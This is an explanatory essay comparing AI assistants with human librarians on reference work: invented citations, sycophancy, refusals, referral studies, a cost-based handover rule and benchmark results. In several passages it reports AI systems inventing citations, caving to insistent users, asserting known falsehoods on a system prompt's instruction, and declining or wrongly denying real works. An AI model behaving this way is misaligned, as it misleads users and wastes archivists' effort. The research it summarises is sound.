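Human raters may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model. Naboulsi built an automatic judge that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number, and did not check whether the works existed. It preferred the fully trained model's reply in 86 percent of pairs, mostly because that reply had more citations. Human raters in a hurry might well favor replies with more citations too.

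### Asking for a source that doesn't exist

A third of Naboulsi's 900 questions asked about papers or court cases that didn't exist, so they had no correct citation. Naboulsi searched four indexes for each invented title and discarded it if any result was within three letters of it. A second program then compared the title's meaning with the closest search results. The program was strict enough to reject some titles that were probably fine, but that was safer than keeping the title of a real work.

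Every model got each question in four versions. Across all 900 questions, the models that had been through later training invented at least one citation in 34 percent of replies to the plain question. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, this rose to 74 percent. Asking only for a longer answer raised it to 45 percent, so length explains just part of the increase. (These figures include a correction that Naboulsi made after finding that the checking software had accepted some false citations. Without it, the rise is from 32 to 57 percent.)

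A model told to supply at least two citations can't do so honestly if none exist, so when it invents them it may simply be following instructions. A fourth version of the question included a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Of the replies to that version, 32 percent contained any citation, compared with 68 percent for the plain question. A reply without a citation may not tell the user that no source exists, but it doesn't send them to look for one. People who want sources should probably ask for any that the assistant can find, and say that none is an acceptable answer.

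Naboulsi's main results come from models built on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, which date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's assistants. Newer models differ widely in how often they decline. On a test called AA-Omniscience, the "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Live in the Future, a website, lists rates of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, all from this spring. GPT-5.5 got 57 percent of the questions right, so it was wrong on about

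$$0.43 \times 0.86 \approx 37 \text{ percent}$$

of them and declined only about 6 percent.

Developers also report on this in *system cards*, which describe how they tested a model. In its June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, however, Anthropic says it found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer that it was unsure of.

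The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a good example of what worries Kalai and colleagues. Anthropic reports that when Mythos 5.1 can't look anything up, it declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. An ordinary accuracy score would therefore rank it above Mythos 5, but Anthropic's net score was slightly lower for the newer model. Kalai and colleagues describe a version of this net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which is their own rule with $t = 0.5$.

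OpenAI's results are harder to interpret. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy point out that the system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

### What search changes

Search can help an assistant find the real source, and several studies have shown that it reduces hallucinations. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, if the search finds nothing convincing, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess. Naboulsi cites a 2025 finding that commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, even though they search a database of cases before answering.

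Search can also mislead an assistant into treating a nonexistent work as real. ChatGPT, for example, took a page that cited "Education governance and datafication" as proof that the article existed. An assistant can avoid this mistake by opening the page and checking whether it contains the work or only mentions it.

Search may help an assistant most by letting it say honestly that it found no source, because it can also say where it looked.

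### When the user insists

An assistant may correctly say it can't find a book, then reverse its answer when the user insists the book is real. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability (2026)* notes that this may happen because the ratings used in training sometimes favor agreeable answers over truthful ones.

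According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests for related problems, including whether a model accepts false premises in a question and whether it gives in under pressure. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. Anthropic also found Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to assert something it knew to be false when the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever sets up the assistant, told it to and it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. A model could easily judge an invented book title to be harmless.

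None of these results is about books or articles. A direct test could start with a user asking for *Tidewater Dreams*, the nonexistent Isabel Allende novel from the 2025 newspaper reading list. Once the assistant said that it couldn't find the book, the user would reply, "I'm sure it's real. My friend has read it." The test would also need obscure real books that the assistant had failed to find, where the user is right to insist. Otherwise, an assistant that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

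A good librarian asks for new information instead of giving in or repeating the first answer. The friend's copy would have a publisher's name and an ISBN, the number that identifies an edition, and the librarian could search for those. If the user can only repeat that the book exists, the assistant has no more reason to believe it than before.

### Denying that a real work exists

An assistant could avoid inventing sources by declining every request, but then nobody would use it. The safeguard in Kalai's experiment also prevented some correct answers. With it, Grok 4 declined 45 more questions in every 100, including about 13 it had been getting right. For the other three models, roughly a fifth to a third of the additional refusals replaced correct answers.

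*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* proves that, for certain sets of questions in mathematical logic, a system that never gives a wrong answer may have to leave a great many unanswered. The proof doesn't establish how often a library's assistant should decline to answer. Deciding that requires measuring hallucinations and unnecessary refusals on the same questions, and *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* recommends counting both.

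An assistant can also be wrong when it says a source doesn't exist, because that is an answer, whereas saying "I couldn't find it" is declining to give one. GPT-5.2 wrongly said that nearly half of the real references in one of Shi and colleagues' tests didn't exist. A test that counts every negative reply as cautious would give the model credit for these mistakes.

Kalai's rule can help an assistant choose between the two sentences. Take the earlier example of journal articles from chatbots, where one failed search left a 95 percent chance that the article was false. With $t = 0.75$, saying that it doesn't exist is worth

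$$0.95 - 0.05 \times 3 = 0.80,$$

which is much better than the zero for "I couldn't find it." For the archival documents, the chance was only 46 percent, and the same claim is worth

$$0.46 - 0.54 \times 3 = -1.16.$$

In that case, the assistant should say only that it didn't find the document. It would make sense to require stronger evidence before telling a historian that a letter doesn't exist, since the historian might then abandon a line of research.

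### How patrons take the news

Patrons don't always believe a librarian who says that a source is invented. Sarah Falls has seen this at the Library of Virginia, according to Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* (2025). The Library Freedom Project trains librarians on the ethics of technology. Its director, Alison Macrina, told 404 Media that in early results from the project's survey, librarians also described patrons getting defensive about whether a chatbot's recommendations were accurate.

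The survey questioned library workers, though Slashdot presented this as a finding about how patrons behave. Wilson (2026), in *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy*, reports that 555 workers responded in September and October 2025, so Macrina spoke before all the responses were in. Respondents may also have been unusually critical of AI. ACRL's *LFP - AI in Libraries Survey* (2025), a post on a librarians' discussion board, reproduces the invitation, which said that the survey reflected the group's "skeptical approach toward AI adoption" and dealt mostly with harms. The survey is good evidence that some patrons get defensive, but it doesn't show how many do.

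Gizmodo suggests that people trust chatbots because chatbots sound authoritative and because users believe in tricks such as adding "don't hallucinate" to a prompt. A Slashdot commenter offered another explanation, that a patron who is told the title is wrong hears "you are wrong." Another commenter advised librarians to say that the computer couldn't find the book right now and that the patron should come back another day. This would avoid the argument, but it is dishonest and an example of negative closure, in which the librarian gets rid of the patron without helping.

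### What a useful "no" contains

Suppose a patron asks for *Tidewater Dreams* by Isabel Allende. A poor reply would be:

> That book doesn't exist. AI chatbots often make up titles, so you should check your sources.

The first sentence is true, but the patron has been given no reason to believe it. The second accuses them of relying on a chatbot, when they may have read about the book in a newspaper. They also leave with nothing to read. A better reply, from a librarian or from an assistant that has really run these searches, would be:

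> I looked for *Tidewater Dreams* in WorldCat, which covers libraries around the world, and on Allende's own list of her books, and it isn't in either. A novel by someone so well known would be listed, so I'm almost certain it was never published. You may have seen it on a summer reading list that ran in some newspapers in 2025. Ten of the fifteen books on that list didn't exist. Allende did write *A Long Petal of the Sea* and *Island Beneath the Sea*, if you'd like one of those. If you saw the title somewhere else, I can look again if you tell me where.

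This reply identifies where the search took place, which matters because an index may not cover the kind of source the patron wants. Naboulsi didn't count a court case as invented just because it was missing from the academic indexes, which don't cover American case law. A patron who hears "I searched an index of journal articles" can point out that they wanted a court case.

The librarian says "almost certain" to show the patron how sure they are, and gives the reason in the same sentence. For a letter in an archive, an honest librarian would be less sure: "It isn't in the online catalog, but the catalog doesn't list every letter, so it may still be there." The International Committee of the Red Cross takes this approach in its notice about AI-generated references, which Gizmodo quotes. The organization first tells researchers that a missing reference doesn't mean it is withholding information,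 then lists AI as only one of several possible explanations.

The newspaper list explains how a sensible person could ask for the book. Mentioning it may make the patron less defensive, though this advice rests on common sense, not an experiment. An assistant should offer such an explanation only if it has evidence for it, because otherwise it may make up a story about where the nonexistent book came from.

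The real novels give the patron something to look at next, and sometimes one of them is the book they wanted. Rebecca Schneider's patron, who wanted *The Devil in the White City*, would not have been helped by hearing only that "Chicago in Black and White" doesn't exist. An assistant has to look up these suggestions too, because titles it offers from memory may not exist either.

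## When should a question go to a human expert, and how?

When a librarian has looked everywhere they can think of, someone else may still be able to help. For example, a collection's archivist may recognize a letter that no catalog lists. But a referral helps only if the other person can handle the question and the patron reaches them, and librarians often check neither.

### How librarians get rid of people

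Catherine Sheldrick Ross, who wanted librarians to interview almost every patron, also worked with Patricia Dewdney on how reference conversations go wrong. They used the name *negative closure* for ending a conversation without having helped. They thought it came from pressure, because a librarian facing a long line "wins" by finishing one question and starting the next. Dilevko (2000), in *My mother can't quite understand why I decided to go to library school*, lists the ten tactics they identified. The librarian may:

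1. give the patron a call number or name a source, without checking that the patron finds it or that it answers the question;
2. immediately send the patron somewhere else, such as another floor or another agency;
3. imply that the patron should have done something else before asking;
4. try to get the patron to accept information that is easier to find than what they need;
5. warn that the topic is too hard, too obscure or too large;
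6. encourage the patron to give up;
7. show that the conversation is over by tone of voice, turning away or starting another task;
8. announce that the search has reached a dead end;
9. claim that the library doesn't have the information, or that it doesn't exist;
10. go off to find a document and never come back.

The first tactic is the *unmonitored referral*. The eighth and ninth can be honest statements if the librarian has searched properly, but they become tactics when the librarian uses them to avoid searching.

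Juris Dilevko found all ten in comments from library students who had posed as patrons at Canadian libraries that receive government publications. Thirty students asked 488 questions at 104 libraries in the winter of 1997–98, and 21 of the students wrote about how the staff had treated them. One librarian promised to be right back, went into the office behind the desk, and was gone when the student looked for her ten minutes later. Another said that finding out how many cars the government owned was "like knowing how many pencils they buy a year." A third refused to believe that the Canadian government had ever published anything about investing in Africa, and suggested talking to an embassy. The government had published on the subject, so this librarian made the same mistake as an AI system that says a real article is made up.

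Commenting was optional, so students with a grievance may have been more likely to comment, though the comments used nearly as many positive adjectives as negative ones. Dilevko doesn't count how often each tactic occurred. The measured results of the same visits were poor, however. Staff fully answered 29 percent of the questions, partly answered another 13 percent, and referred 20 percent elsewhere.

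Staff gave at least a partial answer in 21 percent of conversations with students that lasted less than five minutes, compared with 65 percent of those that lasted 20 minutes or more. This doesn't show that staying longer would have produced an answer. Maryland's survey had found no connection between time and accuracy, and a librarian who has already decided to give up will end the conversation quickly, without an answer.

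Nilsen's *The Library Visit Study* (2004) reports unmonitored referrals in 96 of the 261 visits that library students made to reference desks, or 37 percent. Online, where the librarian typically sends a few web addresses and urges the patron to try them, they occurred in 11 of 40 visits, or 28 percent. With so few online visits, the difference could easily be chance. Nilsen also gave online staff the benefit of the doubt by assuming that a librarian who wrote "Here's a good site" had checked it. Nilsen's *Comparing users' perspectives of in-person and virtual reference* (2006) included 85 online visits and still found unmonitored referrals among the main problems.

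Some patrons find what they need after an unmonitored referral, but the librarian never learns which ones didn't. One of Dilevko's students asked about aerial photographs, and the librarian said she had no idea. When the student didn't leave, the librarian supplied a phone number. It turned out to be out of service, and she probably never found out.

An AI assistant makes an unmonitored referral when it invents a document and sends the user to an archive for it. It hasn't checked that the archive holds the document, and it usually won't hear what happened. This is worse than pointing vaguely at some shelves, which might hold something useful. The archive's staff also have to do the checking that the assistant skipped, as they do at the Library of Virginia and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Advice to "ask a librarian" or "consult a lawyer" can be a polite form of the second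 tactic if the assistant doesn't help the user work out who to ask or what to ask.

### What happened in 1,956 chats

The most detailed study of how librarians make referrals is Dempsey's *Chat Reference Referral Strategies* (2019), from the University of Illinois at Chicago. Dempsey and an assistant went through 11,240 chats from two academic years and found 1,956 in which a patron wanted help finding sources on a subject. Staff referred the patron to a subject specialist in 467 of these chats (24 percent) and made a general referral, such as suggesting an appointment with a librarian, in another 127 (6 percent). They made no referral in 1,160 (59 percent). The remaining 202 (10 percent) ended before anyone gave a real answer, and the transcripts don't show whether somebody left or the connection failed.

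Librarians, the most qualified staff, referred 28 percent of the research questions they took, while graduate assistants referred 21 percent and other staff 17 percent. Graduate assistants were no more likely to refer a question at night or on weekends, when they had no librarian to back them up. Some were reluctant to "bother" the librarians. Dempsey suggests that librarians know better what their colleagues can do, and may worry less that a referral will make them look incompetent.

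The figures for different subjects need some correction. The study says that the social sciences accounted for 52 percent of the questions but only 19 percent of the referrals, while health sciences accounted for 37 percent of the referrals, business for 32 percent, and engineering and technology for 27 percent. These can't be shares of all referrals, because they add up to 115 percent. They make sense as the share of each subject's questions that staff referred. With health sciences at 24 percent of the questions, business at 7 percent and engineering at 3 percent, those four subjects would contribute

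$$0.52 \times 19 + 0.24 \times 37 + 0.07 \times 32 + 0.03 \times 27 \approx 22 \text{ percent},$$

which leaves a plausible two points for everything else. On this reading, staff referred about a third of business questions and a fifth of social science questions.

Dempsey then looked at how patrons responded to the 467 referrals to specialists. Dempsey counted a response as positive if the patron was enthusiastically grateful or said they would contact the specialist, and as neutral if the patron just said "thanks" or "okay."

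| What the staff member did | Positive responses |
|---|---|
| Interviewed the patron in depth | 62% |
| Asked one question or so | 51% |
| Didn't interview the patron | 40% |
| Explained how the specialist could help | 55% |
| Apologized for their own limits | 45% |
| Gave little or no reason | 43% |
| Arranged for a librarian to contact the patron | 65% |
| Used another method, such as giving contact details | Under 50% |

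In-depth interviews were rare, but only 7 percent of the patrons who had one responded negatively. So these patrons, at least, don't seem to have minded the questions. Slightly under half responded positively, whether or not the staff member had tried to find an answer before making the referral.

Staff presented the same specialist in very different ways. One wrote, "She's a wizard with these databases." Others said their own skills were limited, or that they didn't want to give the wrong advice. Explaining how the specialist could help was associated with better responses, but even librarians did so in only about a third of their referrals. Most staff gave only the specialist's subject, as in "our psychology librarian."

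An apology can drive a patron away. In one chat, a patron wanted to narrow a search in CINAHL, an index of nursing and health research, and explained that the search terms themselves didn't matter. The graduate assistant kept saying that the subject was outside their expertise and recommended the health sciences library. They then admitted that they had never used CINAHL and added, "I don't want to keep you hostage to my learning curve." The patron said it was okay and thanked them. Dempsey thought the assistant was trying to cut the chat short. The patron needed somebody who knew how to use the database, not an expert in nursing, so listening to the question would also have widened the choice of people to ask.

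The percentages don't show that interviews or explanations caused the better responses. A patron who answers several questions is already engaged and may be more likely to respond warmly to anything. Librarians could contact only patrons who gave an email address, so those who disliked the idea would often have dropped out of that group. A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody tracked whether patrons contacted the specialist or whether the specialist helped them, so a patron who wrote "I will contact her" and never did would count as a success.

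### Good service or a failure?

Librarians disagree about whether a referral is a good sign. Côté, Kochkina and Mawhinney studied a McGill University chat service staffed only by professional librarians and, in *Do You Want to Chat?*, argued for keeping it that way. They worried that frequent referrals would disappoint patrons who expected immediate help, and saw them as a possible sign that the service needed different staff or more training. In an earlier study at Carnegie Mellon, librarians referred about 28 percent of chats, often quickly when they didn't know the subject, and patrons were dissatisfied.

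Megan Oakleaf and Amy VanScoy took the opposite view in 2010, seeing a referral as part of teaching because it introduces a student to the people who work on a subject. The University of Utah's Marriott Library tells its staff that making a referral doesn't mean they have failed the patron.

A library's referral rate alone doesn't show whether it refers too many questions or too few. A better measure is how often staff make a referral when one is needed. In *Staffing Chat Reference with Undergraduate Student Assistants at an Academic Library*, Keyes and Dworak (2017) examined 451 chats and judged that 27 percent called for a referral. Staff made one in 43 percent of those cases, so about 70 of the roughly 120 patrons who should have had a referral didn't get one. This library made too few referrals, even though a referral rate of 12 percent might have made its staff look admirably self-reliant.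 The type of staff made no significant difference, and Keyes and Dworak concluded that well-trained undergraduates could run a chat service satisfactorily.

This measure depends on somebody's judgment of which chats needed a referral, and experts don't judge this by subject alone. In a later study, *Referring academic library chat reference patrons*, Dempsey (2021) showed subject librarians chats that had ended without a referral, some in their own field and some outside it, and asked whether the patron should have been referred. Subject wasn't a key factor, though she had expected it to matter a great deal. The librarians also considered how well the staff member had interviewed the patron, provided relevant sources, and taught the patron about searching. A skilled generalist could do all of these well enough that the patron didn't need a specialist. Few of the librarians had a formal referral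 policy.

A rule that sends every medical question to a medical librarian would therefore be too crude. A generalist who knew the database could have handled the CINAHL question, while an easy-sounding question in the social sciences might have needed a specialist after a bad interview.

### Passing on the conversation

A specialist who hears only that "a student needs help with nursing" has to start again. *Reference Interviews & Robust Referrals*, from Gonzaga University's Foley Library, calls a referral "robust" when the staff member also contacts the specialist to say that the patron is coming. Dempsey recommends sending the specialist the whole transcript as well, which chat services call submitting a *ticket*. The specialist can then see what the patron asked, what the first librarian learned in the interview, and which searches that librarian tried.

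A ticket also lets the specialist write to the patron first. If the patron has only the specialist's name and email address, nothing happens until the patron writes. The specialist may notice from the ticket that the first librarian gave poor advice, which nobody would discover otherwise.

In the first year of the Chicago study, staff had to copy a transcript into an email by hand to refer a question to a subject specialist, and they submitted 19 tickets. In the second year, new software could convert a chat into a ticket automatically, and they submitted 62. The software is the likeliest reason for the increase, though staff and training also changed between the two years. Librarians submitted 49 of the 62, so the easier process alone didn't lead many graduate assistants to submit tickets.

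Dempsey would send specialists even the transcripts of chats that went well, so they can learn what people in their field are asking. Referring the 1,160 chats that had no referral would have given each of the university's 32 subject librarians only about nine more tickets per semester. The benefit to patrons is less certain, because Dempsey had heard that students seldom reply when a specialist follows up.

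An AI assistant already has the conversation in writing, so it could easily forward the transcript to an expert. It should ask the user first, because people may tell a chatbot things about their health or finances that they wouldn't want a librarian to read. A long conversation also needs a summary at the top, since an expert may not have time to read forty messages. The summary should separate what the user said from what the assistant found or suggested. Otherwise the expert could mistake a reference the assistant invented for one the user had seen in a book.

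### A rule for handing over

An assistant should hand a question to a human expert only when its own expected loss from answering is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the burden of the handover. Similarly, it should ask a clarifying question only when the benefit exceeds the burden.

Suppose that a wrong answer costs the user 10 and a right one costs nothing. The assistant is right 70 percent of the time, an expert is right 90 percent of the time, and a handover costs 1 in waiting and effort. If the assistant answers, the expected loss is

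$$0.3 \times 10 = 3.$$

If it hands the question over, the expected loss is

$$0.1 \times 10 + 1 = 2.$$

It should hand the question over.

This assumes that every user reaches the expert. Suppose instead that only half do, and that the others give up and lose 10, as if they had received a wrong answer. The expected loss from a handover is now

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 10 + 1 = 6.5,$$

which is more than twice the loss from letting the assistant answer. The expert is as good as before, but the referral has become a bad idea.

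The general rule is short. Let $C$ be the cost of an error, $p_A$ and $p_E$ the chances that the assistant and the expert are right, $s$ the share of users who reach the expert, and $h$ the cost of the handover. If a user who doesn't reach the expert loses $C$, the assistant should hand over when

$$C\,(s\,p_E - p_A) > h.$$

If an expert is right 90 percent of the time but only half of users reach the expert, only 45 percent of users get a right answer. In the example, the handover is worthwhile only if at least 89 percent of users reach the expert. None of the chat referral studies described here measured what share of users do, so a library would have to measure it before applying the rule.

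The assistant can do better by giving its own answer as well, clearly marked as uncertain, and then referring the user. Those who don't reach the expert still have an answer that is right 70 percent of the time. With half of users reaching the expert, the loss falls from 6.5 to

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 + 1 = 3,$$

the same as if the assistant had simply answered. If more than half get through, answering and referring is the best choice.

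This matters most when a mistake would be very serious. Take a user who asks whether a symptom needs urgent treatment, and let a wrong answer cost 1,000. An assistant that is right 99 percent of the time has an expected loss of 10. An expert who is right 99.9 percent of the time has an expected loss of 1, plus 1 for the handover. So the assistant should refer the user even though it is nearly always right. But if it says nothing except "see a doctor," and one user in 100 doesn't go and suffers the full loss, the expected loss is

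$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 + 1 \approx 12.$$

That is worse than not referring anybody. If the assistant also says what it thinks, the loss drops to about 2.1. Some users may then decide they don't need the doctor, but even if one in ten stayed home, the loss would be only about 2.9.

A good handover improves several of these numbers at once. If the expert contacts the user, $s$ should rise. An expert who can read the conversation is more likely to understand the question, so $p_E$ may rise too. The user also doesn't have to repeat everything, which lowers $h$.

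The cost $h$ should include the expert's time, which is easy to forget because the user doesn't pay for it. Nine extra tickets a semester are manageable. But if an assistant with a million users a day sent one in a thousand to the same archive, the archive would get a thousand requests a day. Waits would grow and more people would give up, until handovers that would each make sense alone no longer made sense for any user.

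### Learning to defer

The rule needs the chance of being right on each question, because accuracy can vary widely between questions. Suppose the assistant that is right 70 percent of the time is right on 95 percent of easy questions and 45 percent of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If it can tell them apart, it should answer the easy ones, for an average loss of 0.5, and hand over the hard ones, for a loss of 2. Its average loss across all questions is then 1.25, compared with 3 for answering everything and 2 for handing everything over.

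The simplest way to do this is to hand over whenever the assistant's confidence is below some limit. That requires good *calibration*, meaning that the assistant's confidence matches how often it is right. This rule also doesn't account for the expert's accuracy. If the expert got only half of those hard questions right, the user would wait for the handover and end up worse off, with a loss of 6 compared with 5.5 for the assistant's own answer.

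*Learning to defer* is a way of training a system to take both into account. It needs a set of past questions, each with the right answer and the answer that an expert gave. The system has two parts: one answers and the other decides who should answer. Let $d(x)$ be 1 if the system hands over question $x$ and 0 if it answers. Training tries to make the average of the following loss as small as possible:

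$$\text{loss}(x) = \bigl(1 - d(x)\bigr)\,\ell_A(x) + d(x)\,\bigl(\ell_E(x) + h\bigr).$$

Here $\ell_A$ is the loss from the system's answer, and $\ell_E$ is the loss from the expert's. Only one term counts for each question, so the answering part isn't penalized for doing badly on questions that always go to the expert, and it can specialize in the rest.

It is hard to train a model to decide when to hand a question over, because training works by making many tiny adjustments. The decision is all or nothing, so a tiny adjustment usually doesn't change it. One common solution adds "hand over" to the list of possible answers and gives it its own probability. For each past question, training raises the probability of the right answer. If the expert got the question right, it also raises the probability of "hand over." The probabilities have to add up to one, so raising some lowers the others.

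Consider 100 questions that look alike to the system. Its best answer is right for 70 of them, and the expert was right for 90. The best answer gets 70 pushes upward, the other answers share 30, and "hand over" gets 90. After enough training, the probabilities settle in the same proportions:

$$\frac{70}{190} \approx 0.37 \text{ for the best answer}, \qquad \frac{90}{190} \approx 0.47 \text{ for handing over}.$$

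The system picks the larger one and hands the question over. The developer can include a penalty for handovers by weakening the pushes for "hand over". If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for a handover, a handover must raise accuracy by at least 10 percentage points to be worthwhile, and here it raises accuracy by 20.

This works best for questions with a fixed list of answers, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. A chatbot's answer could be any text, so it makes more sense for a separate program to estimate from the conversation how likely the assistant and the expert each are to give a good answer, and then apply the rule. The program still needs past cases in which somebody judged both answers.

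Libraries have plenty of transcripts, but hardly any show whether a referral helped. The Chicago transcripts record whether the staff member made a referral, but not whether the specialist did any better. A system trained to copy those decisions would learn the staff's habits. If most of its examples came from graduate assistants, it might learn to avoid referring questions to librarians. To learn when a referral helps, it would need data on what happened afterwards, and collecting that without exposing what patrons are researching would take some care.

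The expert's answers also go out of date. After the business librarian retires, a system trained on her answers will keep sending questions as if she still worked there. The usual training loss leaves out users who never reach the expert. A developer could count each of these users as an error, which would make the system less likely to refer people to a service with a long wait.

### Handovers from a library's own assistant

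Carnegie Mellon's ScottAI can refer users to specialists in the university's library, as it did in the demonstration about research data. One demonstration can't show how often it refers the right users, or how many of them get help.

ScottAI's mistake about the audiobook service shows where a handover might have helped. The user's doubt was evidence that the answer might be wrong, but ScottAI just repeated the answer, and the user missed a second chance to find out. Library staff could have settled the matter easily. Suppose ScottAI had been 95 percent likely to be right at first, but only 60 percent likely once the user objected. Using the losses from the earlier example, its expected loss from answering would have risen from 0.5 to 4, while the loss from asking a member of staff would have stayed at 2.

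Even without such colleagues, a general-purpose assistant can avoid some of the faults of an unmonitored referral. It can check that the archive exists, has collections covering the right subject and period, and accepts inquiries from the public. Then it can draft the message for the user to send. For a letter that the assistant couldn't find, a useful draft would give the reference exactly as the user had it, say where the user got it, list the catalogs the assistant searched, and explain what the user hopes to learn from the letter. The archivist can use that explanation to suggest another letter if this one doesn't exist. If the reference came from a chatbot, the draft should say so, since that may save the archivist a long search.

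## How well do AI assistants do reference work, and where does the comparison fail?

A fair comparison would give librarians and AI assistants the same questions from real patrons, let both ask clarifying questions, and have judges score the answers without knowing who wrote them. No study described here did all of this. Most scored only the assistant's first reply, and most of the models tested are now more than a year old.

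### An early test at a music library

In *How Well Does ChatGPT Handle Reference Inquiries?*, Lai put 58 questions to the free February 2023 version of ChatGPT, which couldn't search. Patrons had emailed the questions to the McGill University music library, where Lai works. She scored each reply from 1 (poor) to 3 (good) on completeness, accuracy, and whether it offered further help, such as another source or an invitation to contact a librarian.

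| Type of question | Number | Completeness | Accuracy | Further help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities and equipment | 5 | 2.80 | 2.20 | 2.60 |
| Other (jobs, donations) | 10 | 2.70 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Patron records and policies | 8 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Purchase requests | 7 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.14 |
| Known items | 15 | 2.47 | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| Research | 10 | 2.70 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Trouble opening online sources | 3 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

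Most replies covered everything the patron had asked, but only nine of the 58 were entirely correct, and 21 contained nothing correct. The gap between completeness and correctness was widest for research questions, where eight of the ten replies were complete but six contained nothing correct.

Lai also rated how much effort each question would take a librarian. The three easiest questions averaged 2.67 for accuracy, and every harder level averaged between 1.50 and 1.81. The easiest questions also scored a perfect 3.00 for further help, while no other level scored above 2.00. These averages don't support her conclusion that harder questions generally got better further help.

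One patron wanted a recording of a Mozart quintet that a friend had heard on the radio. ChatGPT invented a student ensemble at McGill and sent the patron to the music school. A librarian realized that the friend might have meant the clarinetist Anthony McGill, and found a recording of him playing the quintet. Like the request for *Oranges and Peaches*, this one had been garbled as it was passed along, and the librarian solved it the same way, by doubting the details. Lai didn't score the staff's replies, though, so the study can't show how often they did better than ChatGPT.

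*Complex questions and quality answers* repeated this kind of test with 84 library questions and two small models from 2024. It found that ChatGPT 4o-mini suggested more resources as questions got harder but still didn't answer them completely.

### Newer tests

In 2025, Whitfield and Yang, two librarians at Rider University, published a test of four chatbots on 28 questions from their own chat service. They rated each chatbot's first reply out of ten on each of four criteria: accuracy, relevance, friendliness and how well it taught the patron. Shen (2026), in *Popular GenAI Chatbots Vary in Capabilities to Answer Academic Reference Questions*, reports the totals out of 1,120: 592 (53 percent) for Gemini, 542 for ChatGPT 4.0, 502 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 433 for Copilot. The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Shen also points out that Whitfield and Yang knew which chatbot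 had written each reply and didn't say when they ran the test.

The Washington Post tested nine free AI tools with librarians' help in the summer of 2025. Asia Business Daily's *The Most Accurate Free AI Revealed... ChatGPT Ranks Second, Who Is No.1?* reports that Google's AI Mode scored highest, with 60.2 out of 100, ChatGPT with GPT-5 came second with 55.1, and Meta AI scored lowest, with 33.7. The 30 questions targeted the tools' weaknesses, so these scores don't estimate how often the tools would be right at a reference desk.

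Neither test included answers from librarians, and we can't assume that librarians would have scored close to 100. They got only about 55 percent of factual questions right in the old unobtrusive tests.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Vanderbilt University's medical center. Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing five generative AI chatbots’ answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*, had medical librarians write evidence summaries for 45 clinical questions, then gave the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok between January and April 2025. Pairs of librarians compared the main points of each of the 225 chatbot answers with the librarian's:

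- 47 answers made the same points as the librarian's.
- 151 agreed wherever they overlapped, but one or both answers made extra points.
- 26 disagreed with the librarian on one point.
- One agreed on nothing.

Of the 225 answers, 198 (88 percent) didn't contradict the librarian. In 132 of the answers that differed only by extra points, the librarian's summary included something the chatbot left out, and in 70 the chatbot included something the librarian left out. The librarians' summaries were at least three times as long on average, which gave them more room for extra points.

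One of the two judges had always written the librarian's summary, and nobody checked which answers were correct. The one complete disagreement, about predicting recovery from strokes, reflected a real difference of opinion that other chatbots also reported.

The chatbots did well, but the test left out the reference interview. Chatbots wrote the questions in a standard medical format that names the type of patient, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. A patron who could write a question like that would hardly need an interview. Blasingame and colleagues mention two other studies in which chatbots' answers to health questions got higher ratings when researchers wrote the prompts than when members of the public did. This suggests that the opening request still matters a great deal, even when a model can give good answers on the subject.

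Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) published *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* this October, but they ran the test in August and September 2024. Thirteen health librarians asked six tools for articles on two topics. Of the distinct articles that ChatGPT listed, 81 percent didn't exist, compared with 6.5 percent for Perplexity and none for OpenEvidence, a medical tool. Nearly everything from Perplexity and OpenEvidence was relevant, while librarians had to look at about three results from a simple PubMed search to find one relevant article. But librarians who typed the same words usually got different lists, so these tools are a poor choice for a search that others must be able to repeat.

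More recent tests measure only part of the job. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a program that searches the biology literature on behalf of a language model. With the program, GPT-5.4 answered research questions that it would otherwise have declined, and its answers were right as often as before. It still scored well below the human experts, who were biologists rather than librarians.

In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots handled false stories spread by foreign governments surprisingly well. When researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. Librarians are likewise supposed to help patrons judge who is responsible for a source. Caulfield, an expert on information literacy, told NPR that he now prefers to start with chatbots or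 Google's AI Mode when he needs sources outside his field.

### Do patrons with different names get the same service?

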